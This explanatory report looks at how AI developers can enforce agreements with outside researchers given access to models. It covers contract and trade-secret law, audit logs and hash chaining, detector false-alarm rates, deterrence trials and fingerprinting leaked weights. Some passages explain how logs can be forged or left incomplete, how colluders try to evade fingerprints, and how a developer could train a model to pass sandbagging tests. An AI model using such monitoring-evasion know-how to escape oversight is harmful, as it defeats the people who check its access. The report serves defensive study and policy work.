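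American courts focus more on compensation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US case law, the agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The loss from leaked weights is hard to prove, which helps to justify an agreed sum. California law is more favourable to the drafter, because the party that objects to the sum in a business contract must show that it was unreasonable when the contract was made.

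These rules mostly prevent developers from using the cheap option in Becker's model, which is to catch few offenders and punish them very heavily. Suppose a breach does $100,000 of damage and has a 7.5% chance of leading to a penalty, as in the earlier example. The contract would have to charge about $1.3 million for the expected penalty to equal the damage. A US court would probably strike that out, because the extra $1.2 million would not compensate for any loss. An English court might consider the argument that leaks are hard to detect, but it could still find a penalty of 13 times the damage disproportionate. In the United States, then, a developer would do better to set separate sums for separate breaches and record how it estimated them.

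### Henderson and Lemley's case against AI terms

A more basic objection is that the terms may not be enforceable at all. Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in a law-review article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, that AI companies had suspended accounts but had never sued a user for money or an injunction under their terms. They think this is because the companies would have a weak case. Their argument is mainly about the standard terms that AI companies attach to public services and open models, so each step needs to be checked against an agreement that a university has signed.

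A software company can sue a customer who breaks its licence for copyright infringement, because without the licence the customer had no right to copy the program. Model weights, however, are probably not protected by copyright. US copyright requires a human author, but a largely automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Weights are also functional, and the Copyright Act excludes processes and methods of operation.

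US courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody writes it by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because software produces object code by translating a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no such original. This seems right, but no US court had ruled on the question when they wrote, and a judge might count developers' choices about data and training as authorship. UK law may also offer more protection. Since 1988 it has treated the person who makes the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, although it isn't clear that weights would qualify.

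Without copyright, the developer has to sue for breach of contract, and that claim may fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or duplicate state law. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply this even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because a company could otherwise use a contract to recreate a monopoly that Congress had refused it.

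Judges disagree about how far the rule reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence that came with a software package, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed it. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, refused to let X use its terms to stop a company from scraping public posts that X didn't own.

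The best argument for enforcing research agreements comes from Alsup's own opinion. He distinguished X's mass-market terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which fairly describes a developer's agreement with a university. Purpose limits should also be easier to enforce than restrictions on copying. Henderson and Lemley think some narrow responsible-use terms, such as a rule against impersonating people, could survive because they have little to do with copyright.

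A leaker breaks the clause most vulnerable to copyright preemption, because a promise not to copy or share the weights covers the same acts as copyright law, reproduction and distribution. The developer would have to argue that the promise is about secrecy. That argument is reasonable because trade-secret law has largely escaped preemption, but it works only while the weights are secret.

Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the computer-crime statutes would help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the federal hacking law merely by misusing a system they have permission to enter. A researcher who runs an unapproved project on an approved account therefore probably doesn't break it. Someone who borrows a colleague's login is at more risk, because Henderson and Lemley accept that password sharing might break the law and that hacking past a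 password could. So this statute gives a hosted research system, with its personal accounts and closed areas, more protection than a public chatbot.

They also suspect that developers don't want to sue. Many AI companies trained their models on scraped websites, sometimes against the sites' own terms. If such a company persuaded a judge to enforce its terms strictly, everyone suing it could use the ruling against it. This matters less in a dispute with a single university over a leaked file, because the developer could frame the case as a breach of confidence and avoid the issue of scraping.

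The argument is strong against public terms but much weaker against signed research agreements. Henderson and Lemley say that some terms might be enforceable where a user actually agreed to them. They also worry that terms can deter legitimate research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned users who infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers who were testing whether image models would reproduce copyrighted pictures complained that the wording had a chilling effect, and Midjourney later dropped it.

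### Genius v. Google

Better evidence doesn't fix a weak legal claim. The website Genius, where music fans transcribe song lyrics, suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius hid a mark in the lyrics by arranging straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red handed" in Morse code. In 2019 Genius said it had found the pattern in more than 100 songs on Google.

Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. It sued instead for breach of its terms of service, which prohibited this kind of copying. Google had obtained the text from a lyrics supplier, and argued that it had paid the rights holders for permission to show the words. A trial judge dismissed the claim in 2020. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

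Genius lost on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the court assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, so the judges took the copying as given, and none of them rejected the apostrophes as evidence. Henderson and Lemley recount that the appeals court found the contract claim preempted because it was "coextensive with an exclusive right already safeguarded by the Act".

Genius used a watermark, not a fingerprint, since every visitor saw the same apostrophes. Even if a fingerprint in a model's weights identified the team that leaked them, a New York court might dismiss the developer's claim for the same reason. A signed agreement might not prevent this, because that court has been more willing than most to look past the contract to the right the plaintiff is trying to enforce. A developer that wants to rely on fingerprints should therefore consider which state's law and courts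 its agreement names. It can also act on a match without going to court, by ending the team's access to its other models.

### Strangers who download a leak

Suppose the student in the earlier example posts the weights on a public site and a thousand strangers download them. The strangers never agreed to the developer's terms, so they can't breach them. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." The rule that only Google may supply AlphaFold 3's weights means that someone who finds them elsewhere has no permission to use them, but that matters legally only if the developer has a right, such as an IP right, against people who never signed.

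Copyright would be the most useful right because it binds everybody and lets an owner demand that websites remove infringing copies. Website operators often comply without asking whether the copyright is valid. Meta sent such demands after the LLaMA leak and eventually gave up. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, anyone who contested a demand would have a good chance of winning.

Trade-secret law looks more promising. In the United States, a developer can sue a person who acquires or uses a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody leaked it in breach of a duty. English courts impose a similar duty of confidence on a recipient who knows, or ought to know, that information is confidential. Someone who downloads a file labelled "leaked weights" would be at risk under either rule, but a start-up that innocently uses a renamed copy a year later probably would not be.

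Trade secret protection can also vanish quickly. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), the film industry wanted an injunction against a man who had posted a program for defeating DVD encryption. A California appeals court refused because the program had already spread so widely that the encryption method was probably no longer a secret. Popular model weights could spread that widely within days, so a developer would need to go to court almost at once.

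Trade-secret law also does not prevent distillation in most cases. Henderson and Lemley note that the law expressly permits reverse engineering, and that a boilerplate contract clause forbidding it might be preempted.

A use agreement can also help the developer bring a trade-secret claim against someone who stole the weights without ever signing it. Trade-secret law requires the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A judge would be more likely to find that the developer had done so if it had vetted recipients, named the machines on which they could store the weights, and checked that they deleted the file. If it had sent the weights to thousands of people after a two-minute form, the thief's lawyers would argue that it had never kept them secret. A clause could therefore help the developer against the thief even if no court would enforce it against the original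 recipient.

### Penalties set by statute

Data schemes can sometimes rely on statutory penalties. These avoid several of the problems above, because the state doesn't have to prove a financial loss, and criminal penalties apply to the individual who broke the law even if only the university signed the agreement.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| US Census confidentiality law | A sworn researcher discloses protected records | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
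| UK Digital Economy Act 2017 | Someone who received personal information for research discloses it unlawfully | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 170 | Anyone knowingly or recklessly obtains, discloses or keeps personal data without the consent of the organization responsible for it | Unlimited fine, no prison |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A vetted researcher no longer meets the conditions for access to a large platform's data | Loss of access |

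The Census law applies to outside researchers because the Census Bureau has them take the same lifelong oath as its employees before they can use restricted records. The statute sets a fine of $5,000, but a general federal sentencing law raises the limit to $250,000.

There appears to be no public record of an outside researcher being convicted under the Census law or the research provisions of the Digital Economy Act. The UK's Information Commissioner does prosecute people under section 170, but none of them seems to be a researcher from a vetted scheme. Most are employees who looked up or took records without a good reason, and they typically pay fines of hundreds of pounds.

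The lack of convictions is hard to interpret. The threat of prison may deter academics very well, but agencies may also miss breaches or prefer to handle them with bans and quiet warnings. Attribution is also harder in a criminal case, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a professor, and not a student with the password, sent the file.

Section 170 also excuses a disclosure that was justified in the public interest, and a researcher who leaked material to expose a danger would claim this defence.

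All four laws protect data, not models, so none of them would apply to someone who leaked weights that contained no personal information. The closest US equivalent for weights is the criminal law on trade secrets, under which a thief faces up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. In an ordinary case, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. That would be easy if a student had sold the weights to a rival company, but harder if the student had posted them for free because they thought everyone should have them.

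Article 40 carries the lightest penalty but has the most careful procedure. A national regulator grants researchers vetted status, which entitles them to data from the largest online platforms. The regulator must investigate and let the researcher respond before ending that access. This makes the regulator slower to act than OpenAI, which can cut off a safety researcher without notice, but less likely to punish someone for what a colleague did with their password. No researcher is publicly known to have lost access this way, though the full system only opened in October 2025.

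## Audit logs, and trials of whether monitoring changes behaviour

A developer can't impose any of these penalties until it learns that someone has broken the terms. On a hosted system, it would usually learn this from an audit log, so the log largely determines the chance of detection, the first factor in the expected-penalty formula. Logging may also deter violations if people behave differently when they know they are being monitored, and a few trials have tested whether they do.

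### One student's afternoon in the log

When one of the professor's students logs in, the host records the account, the time, the network address and how the student proved their identity, such as with a password and a hardware key. It also gives the session a number and attaches it to every later log entry from that session, so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened.

For each prompt the student sends, the host can store the text, the model's answer, the model version and the settings, including whether the safety classifiers were on. A host that wants to keep less data can store only the times and lengths of prompts and answers. Those records would still reveal someone collecting answers in bulk for distillation, but not someone asking about nerve agents.

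Next the student runs a short program that records the model's activations in three layers. The host can keep the program, a record of which layers it read and the amount of data it produced. The program is the most useful of these to a reviewer, because forty lines of code often make clear what the student was looking for, which nobody could tell from the activation values alone.

If the student then fine-tunes the model, the host can keep the training examples and give the altered model its own identifier. The host can then see who has used the altered model, and find it when someone has to delete it at the end of the project.

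The last entry is for a file the student exports. The host can record its name, size and destination, who approved it, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If an identical file later appears on a public site, the host can compute its hash and match it to the log to find the session it came from.

Such logging is increasingly expected. ETSI, a European standards body, has published security requirements for AI data centres that include storing AI-related logs securely for auditing and forensic analysis, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

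### Making changes to the log visible

A log is poor evidence if whoever keeps it can edit it. In a dispute over a breach, the developer both makes the accusation and keeps the log, so an honest researcher has good reason to want a record that nobody can change without being detected.

The usual technique is hash chaining. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. In a chain, the host computes each log entry's code from that entry's text and the previous entry's code.

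The table shows three entries with invented four-character codes. (SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character codes.) Someone later changes the export in entry 2 from 40 GB to 4 MB.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Code recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, account 17 logs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:20, account 17 exports 40 GB | b930, from this text and 7c1e | e85d |
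| 3 | 14:31, account 17 logs out | 4fa2, from this text and b930 | 11c6 |

A reviewer who recomputes the codes gets e85d for entry 2, where the log has b930, and knows that something has changed. The forger could replace b930 with e85d, but then the code for entry 3 would be wrong. A forger with full control of the log could correct that code and every later one too.

The host therefore needs to deposit the latest code somewhere it can't alter it, for instance by emailing it to the university every hour. If the university holds 4fa2 and the log now ends in 11c6, the university can see that the log was forged. The host can then rewrite only the entries made since the last deposit without detection.

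An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit, but it can't show who was at the keyboard, because a student can lend a friend a hardware key as easily as a password.

The chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, either. If the logging software crashed for ten minutes, or an administrator copied a file by a route that the software doesn't watch, there is no entry for the chain to protect. A host can partly check for gaps by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the network's count of outgoing data. If 40 GB left the network and the log accounts for only 4 GB, the log is incomplete.

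### A hundred false alarms for each breach

Somebody also has to read the log, or at least the suspicious parts. Suppose a large host has 10,000 sessions a day, of which one is a breach. Its detector flags 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions, which would be very good performance. Each day it produces

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

So only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of breaches and 99% of innocent sessions. Innocent sessions are so much more common than breaches that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the real detections. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 innocent sessions.

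Reviewing 101 alarms at 15 minutes each takes about 25 hours, roughly a full working day for three reviewers. If the host has staff to check only 20, picked at random, the chance of catching the breach that day falls from 99% to about 20%. A host that advertised the detector's 99% as its own detection rate would be overstating that rate about fivefold.

Vetted research programmes have the advantage of being small. With 200 sessions a day and the same rate of breaches, the detector would raise about two false alarms a day, and one person could investigate both properly. A real breach would occur about once every 50 days, after about a hundred false alarms, and by then the reviewer may have stopped expecting one.

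The 1% figure is probably too low for safety research, where alarming prompts are often part of the approved work. If a filter built for the public flagged 30% of innocent sessions, the small programme would have 60 false alarms a day. A second filter wouldn't help much if it flagged the same words.

A better detector would automatically check sessions against the approved project. For example, it would flag a team approved for work on sandbagging that starts asking about pathogens. The host would need project descriptions specific enough to check against, because a description like "AI safety research" would cover almost anything.

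### Checking what leaves

The host can rely less on alarms if it limits what researchers can do and inspects what they take out. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the health records of patients in England, is a well-documented example. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs it with NHS England, which controls the data.

According to the Bennett Institute (2025), researchers never handle the patient records. They write code on their own computers and test it on dummy data that the platform generates. Then they put the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and press a button to run it on the real records inside a secure data centre. They can view the resulting tables and graphs in a tool called Airlock, which blocks very large files and certain file types.

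To take a result out, a researcher fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what they have done to protect patients. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), two checkers who have passed an exam then grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Nothing leaves until both approve it. Under OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy*, researchers may take out only aggregated figures, with small numbers suppressed, and the figures must not identify a patient, doctor or GP practice. UK Biobank's research platform had no comparable check.

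The checks take little staff time. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers answered 91% of them within a week. They timed themselves on 75 requests and spent less than ten minutes on about 55% of them and less than half an hour on about 95%. By late 2022 the service was receiving more than 40 requests a month. If two checkers each spend half an hour on every request, 40 requests take 40 hours, about one person's working week.

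These figures measure workload. They don't show how well the checks work, because the Bennett Institute did not report how many files its checkers rejected or how many risky ones they missed.

An AI developer couldn't copy the procedure unchanged, because a trained person can read a table of patient counts but not a gigabyte of activations. The developer would have to rely more on limiting how much data leaves. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. If a team could export at most 100 MB a week, copying the whole model would take about 27 years. A size limit wouldn't stop small secrets from leaking, however. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards fits in a few hundred bytes, and a checker might mistake it for an ordinary result and approve it.

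### Letting the public watch

OpenSAFELY also publishes its *Event log*, where anyone can see each request to run code, with the project, the institution, the researcher's name, the time and whether the run succeeded. A copy from September 2025 shows a University of Bristol project on illness after COVID-19 with 836 of 896 jobs finished, and an earlier attempt that failed after one job out of 904. Each user, project and organisation has also had a separate page since 2023 (OpenSAFELY, *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added*, 2023). The OpenSAFELY site links to all the analysis code ever run, and researchers have to make their code public once they share any results.

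Publication helps enforcement in two ways. Outsiders can save copies, which makes it hard for the host to alter the record later, much as depositing a hash with the university does. Publication also increases the informal penalty that Nagin describes, because colleagues can see what someone ran. This depends on colleagues looking, and most people are unlikely to read other people's code.

In AI safety research, the code can be the dangerous part of a log entry. Publishing a script that strips a model's safeguards, for example, would leak what the developer wants to keep private. The developer could publish the rest of the entry (who ran how many jobs, for which project and when) and let a few cleared reviewers see the code.

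Logs can also leak sensitive data. Researchers' programs write error messages to log files as they run, and occasionally print a few rows of patient data among them. OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) announced that users would see only the last 10 kilobytes of each log file, usually a few hundred lines, while the platform stores the full version securely. The equivalent risk is larger for an AI developer, because a year of logs from a programme that tests safeguards contains the prompts that got past them. A thief might prefer those logs to any single team's results.

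### The researchers' privacy

Logs also let a developer see how outside researchers are testing its models. Suppose the professor's team has written 300 prompts designed to catch a model sandbagging. If the developer reads them, it could train the next model to pass, and no one outside the company would know that the test had become worthless. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), which describes OpenMined's projects, calls this "teaching to the test" and adds that keeping their prompts as intellectual property could make it easier for auditors to run a business.

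Researchers currently have to trust developers to respect their privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that when evaluators work through a developer's API, the developer could in principle observe everything they do. Some developers promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning that they will not store prompts and answers. It is unclear whether outside evaluators get this option, or how they could verify that the developer was keeping its promise. They also have little leverage to insist on it, because developers give them access voluntarily.

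OpenAI's early-access terms for safety researchers illustrate the imbalance. They don't specify how long the company will keep the prompts and answers it reviews, and they allow OpenAI to use volunteered feedback without restriction.

Shorter retention protects researchers' ideas but weakens enforcement. If a host deletes everything after 30 days and a leak comes to light after six months, the host can't use the log to trace it. The host could compromise by keeping the text of prompts for, say, 90 days and the rest (accounts, times, file sizes and hashes) for several years. After 90 days, it could still match a leaked file to an export but could no longer read the team's prompts.

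Developers also have good reasons to read the text. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials among the main risks of outside access. A thief with a valid password looks like the researcher at login, and may be detectable only through requests the researcher would never make. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers learn about weaknesses that would help an attacker, and that people who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer that sees a successful attack in the log can also fix the vulnerability the same day, while the team's paper might be months away.

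These are reasons to read a session after an alarm, but not to let the staff who train the next model browse the prompts. A use agreement could forbid such browsing, and the developer could help show that it complies by recording who opens the log and giving the university that record.

Handing some of the work to a third party would go further. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) suggests that independent bodies, such as universities or the US government's shared research computing programme, could choose the researchers. The developer would trace misuse to the body's API key, and the body would be responsible for it. This would hide the researcher's name from the developer but weaken attribution, since the developer could identify only an institution. The developer would still see the prompts. The proposal would also let researchers appeal if a developer suspended their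 work, which matters more when the developer may have disliked what it read.

In a stricter arrangement, the third party would hold the log. The developer would receive alarms and totals, and would have to give its reasons before it could read the text of a session. But the model has to process a prompt to answer it, so a developer that runs the model on its ordinary servers could still make its own copy of the prompt.

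A secure enclave largely solves this, and OpenMined has used one to let researchers test a model on confidential data without showing the data to the model's owner. OpenMined is also developing features to keep researchers' code private. That would benefit researchers, but the code was the most informative log entry for a reviewer, so someone other than the developer would have to be able to inspect it.

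### Warnings to hospital staff

None of this establishes that people behave better when they know about the log. The most relevant trial took place at a large American teaching hospital whose software flags employees who open a patient's record without being part of the patient's care team. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 employees flagged in the first seven months of 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night and did not contact the other 225. The email said that the system had identified the recipient as opening a record with no known work purpose, and that doing so was a privacy violation.

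Four of the employees who got the email (2%) committed another violation. In the other group 90 employees (40%) did, with 326 further violations between them. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the difference came from the message and whatever people feared might follow. This fits Nagin's view that the prospect of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty.

The effect is almost suspiciously large, and problems in the write-up make it harder to trust. The trial is labelled nonrandomized on the title page, but the recipients are described as "randomly selected" in the text. The methods section mentions a statistical test of Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals, which seems to belong to another paper. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of snooping. Even so, a gap between 2%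 and 40% is hard to explain by an uneven split between the groups, unless the hospital chose whom to email in some systematic way.

It is less clear why the email worked. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first. This suggests that people kept looking up one person, perhaps a relative, and some may not have realised that the hospital prohibited this without written permission. For them, the email was as much a reminder of the rule as a threat. Others may have started asking a colleague to look, which the software would not have connected to them.

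The employees in this trial were more like vetted researchers than the subjects of the other two. They were professionals using their own accounts on a monitored system, with careers to lose. A similar email would cost the host of a model almost nothing to send, and would probably stop a good deal of casual misuse, such as a student running a side project on the team's allowance.

Two differences limit the comparison. The trial measured second offences by people the hospital had already caught, so it does not estimate how many first offences monitoring prevented. First offences matter most for model weights, because a student can copy the whole set in one. The hospital also later confirmed that every flagged access was a real violation, whereas a host with a hundred false alarms per breach would accuse a hundred innocent researchers for each guilty one. The host would do better to ask whether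 the session belonged to the approved project, though people would soon ignore even that question if it arrived every week.

### Warnings to intruders

The best-known experiment on computer warnings is much less useful. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up honeypots, computers that exist only so researchers can watch intruders attack them, on an American university's network. After an intruder broke in, some machines displayed a notice that the university monitored the system and that unauthorised users could face discipline or prosecution, while others displayed nothing. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 machines, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 machines. The notice shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or come back less often.

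This would be decent evidence that warnings work if the intruders had been reading them. Maimon was sure they were. Roberts (2014), in *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*, quotes him as saying, "These are people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer."

Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, had doubts and repeated the experiment on the same network for a year. He added a third group of machines that displayed meaningless Latin filler of the same length as the warning. Intruders compromised 410 machines and started 3,795 sessions. He found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In 3,619 of the sessions, nobody pressed a key. The remaining 176 came from 25 internet addresses.

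In a second study, at Cambridge, he asked everyone who logged in to type the number 5. Of 78,493 logins with a correct password, 99 passed.

The original design had favoured automated attackers over human ones, because it let intruders in only after 150 to 200 wrong passwords, and few people would try that many. Vetterl suggests that the text simply confused the attackers' software. Mirai, a well-known attack program, looks for a password prompt by reading a machine's output in small chunks, and a long message can confuse cruder programs that read only a fixed amount.

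Vetterl concludes that warning banners have no deterrent effect, but his data don't support so strong a conclusion. Only 25 addresses were behind the human-looking sessions, so he couldn't test whether a warning deters people, as he acknowledges. Over all sessions, those with the warning ended at a rate 38% higher than those without any text, compared with the 29% he quotes from the original study. For sessions with Latin filler, which contains no threat, the rate was 50% higher, so fear probably didn't shorten the visits. Both of his estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

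Later trials by Maimon's group are inconclusive. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a surveillance notice affected intruders' use of commands. According to Vetterl, the trial found that the notice made intruders less likely to type any commands but did not reduce repeat visits. Another follow-up, which the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon* summarises, found that a banner had no significant overall effect on whether intruders looked through files or changed permissions. Vetterl's objection about software applies to both trials.

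The banner trials therefore offer almost no evidence either way about vetted researchers. Researchers often use hosted models through scripts that send thousands of prompts while nobody looks at the screen, so nobody might see a notice displayed at login. An email to a named person, like the hospital's, at least has a chance of being read.

### Signed promises

Having people sign a statement that they are telling the truth is cheaper than monitoring them. A widely cited 2012 paper claimed that people cheat less if they sign at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Governments began redesigning forms accordingly.

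*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants. All five people who wrote the original 2012 paper also co-wrote this one. Participants rolled dice or solved puzzles, reported their own scores and could earn more by exaggerating. Signing first made no difference to their honesty. The last study repeated one of the 2012 experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101, and would probably have detected even a very small effect.

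They also re-examined the original field experiment, in which 13,488 customers reported their mileage to a car insurer. The two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which shouldn't happen when thousands of people are assigned at random. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the year after this re-examination, after outside analysts found strong evidence that the insurance data had been fabricated.

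Kristal and colleagues note that they tested where people sign, so their results don't settle whether signing is better than not signing. The evidence on that question is thin but slightly encouraging. In one small experiment, *Collective Honesty?*, two of 20 people who signed exaggerated their scores, compared with nine of 23 who didn't sign. With groups that small, a few people acting differently would change the result. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven much larger preregistered studies and concludes that written oaths might reduce cheating, but only a little.

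The participants were mostly strangers who could gain a few dollars by lying and had no penalty to fear. Signing a use agreement, by contrast, exposes a researcher or their university to sanctions, and these studies don't measure the effect of that. They are more relevant to declarations that nobody checks, such as a university's written confirmation that it has destroyed its copy of a dataset. A host will learn little about whether the copy is gone by moving the signature box, and more by asking to see the deletion records.

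## Tests of tracing a leaked model to its recipient

If downloaded weights leak, the file itself may be the only evidence of who was responsible, so the developer has to mark each recipient's copy before sending it.

Some leaked models, including Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, reportedly carried identifying marks. Data schemes can also give each project different participant identifiers to help trace leaks. But most of the evidence on how well marks work in models comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers mark some copies, alter or combine them, and check whether they can still tell whose they were.

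### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

A developer can hide a fingerprint in a model's weights. In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) assign each recipient a secret list of numbers. While training that recipient's copy, the developer adjusts the weights of one layer until a secret calculation on them gives a result close to the list. These changes barely affect the model's answers because it has far more weights than it needs. To trace a leaked copy, the developer repeats the calculation on its weights and compares the result with every recipient's list. A perfect match scores 1, while an uninvolved recipient scores 0 on average.

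The drawback is that the developer needs the file. If the professor's student sold the weights to a company that used them to run a chatbot, the developer could type questions into the chatbot but couldn't inspect the weights. The developer might ask a court to order the company to hand them over, but would first need some evidence that the company was using the developer's model.

For that situation, the developer can use secret question-and-answer pairs. It trains the professor's copy to answer certain questions in an unusual way and trains other recipients' copies to answer them differently. Later it asks the suspect service those questions and checks which recipient's answers it gets. Pairs are harder to add than marks in the weights because they change what the model says, and too many can make it perform worse.

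Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González put both kinds of mark into a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. They used federated learning, in which institutions jointly train a model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their data. Each of 100 simulated participants received its own marked copy, as members of a research consortium might. The marks in the weights worked almost as well as in ordinary training, but the pairs failed to identify any participant until the researchers changed the training method.

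### Codes against collusion

Recipients who compare their copies can find some of the differences and try to obscure them. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) illustrates this with the example of a film distributor that sends advance copies to reviewers. The distributor makes two slightly different versions of every scene, labelled 0 and 1, and sends each reviewer a different sequence of versions, called a codeword. Two reviewers could splice together scenes from their copies and leak the result.

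| | Codeword over six scenes | Scenes that match the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked film | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | |
| Guilty reviewer A | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 4 |
| Guilty reviewer B | 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 5 |
| Innocent reviewer C | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 6 |

The spliced film happens to match C's codeword exactly, so a distributor who accused whoever matched best would accuse C, the only innocent person in the table.

Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed fingerprinting codes in the 1990s to prevent this. A fingerprinting code consists of a set of codewords and a tracing procedure, and is designed to work against up to c colluders. Its one assumption is that colluders can use only versions they hold, so where all their copies agree, as A's and B's do in scenes 1, 4 and 5, the leaked film must agree too. The tracing procedure can err by accusing no one or by accusing an innocent recipient. Longer codewords make both errors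 rarer. At a given length, requiring stronger evidence reduces false accusations but lets more colluders escape.

Gábor Tardos later found codes about as short as the theory allows, and most recent work on models uses them. The distributor secretly decides how common each version of a scene will be. Suppose only 10% of copies get version 1 of some scene, and the leaked film contains it. Each recipient who was sent that version gains 3 points, and everyone else loses a third of a point. In general, if a share p of copies has the version in the leak, the score changes by

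match: +√((1 − p)/p)  no match: −√(p/(1 − p))

An innocent recipient's expected score for the scene is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓, which is zero. It stays at zero whichever versions the colluders pick, because they don't know what anyone else received. The colluders' scores tend to rise with every scene.

In the digit experiment, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González wanted at most a one-in-a-million chance of accusing any given innocent participant. After 1,000 questions, an innocent participant's score is typically about 32 points above or below zero, and by their formula the developer should accuse only participants who score about 190 or more. With 100 participants, the chance of accusing at least one innocent participant is then at most about one in 10,000.

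How long a codeword needs to be depends much more on the number of colluders than on the number of recipients. Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Trace*, give an approximation for planning:

length ≈ 4.9 × c² × ln(N/ε) ÷ (1 − 2e)²

Here N is the number of recipients, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing an innocent, and e is the share of marks that the developer misreads. With ε at 0.1%, the formula gives these lengths:

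| Recipients | Colluders | Every mark read correctly | 15% of marks misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 230 | 460 |
| 100 | 3 | 510 | 1,040 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 610 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 10 | 5,700 | 11,600 |

Increasing the number of recipients from 100 to 1,000 adds only a fifth to the length, but increasing the number of colluders from three to ten multiplies it by eleven. This suits a research programme with many recipients, as long as few of them conspire. The developer still shouldn't expect to catch every conspirator because, as Cohen and colleagues note, colluders can always leak one member's copy unedited, and nothing in that copy points to the others.

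Cohen and colleagues also use these codes to mark a model's text, so that a developer could trace it to the account that requested it, even if several users had mixed their outputs. For hosted access, this might help trace a published answer after the log has expired. Their results are mathematical proofs, though, and tracing text to an account requires a much longer passage than detecting that the model wrote it.

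### Up to 24,576 secret pairs in one model

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test on language models. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and tested how many question-and-answer pairs it could hold. They call each pair a fingerprint, but when several copies share a pair, only a copy's full set of pairs identifies its recipient.

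In earlier designs, the questions were either easy to spot or harmful to the model. Learning strings of random words hardly disturbs the model, but a company running a stolen copy would spot them at once. Ordinary English questions blend in, but training the model to give random answers to them damages it, and performance dropped noticeably beyond 256 question-answer pairs.

Nasery and colleagues kept the questions in ordinary English and chose better answers. Each question is the first 16 tokens of a sentence (a token is a word or part of one), and the answer is the next token. To choose it, they ranked the model's possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the next three. The answers are therefore sensible but uncommon. For example, one question about documentation often being overlooked ends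 with "until the", and the marked model continues with "final stages". The unmarked model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 1.4%.

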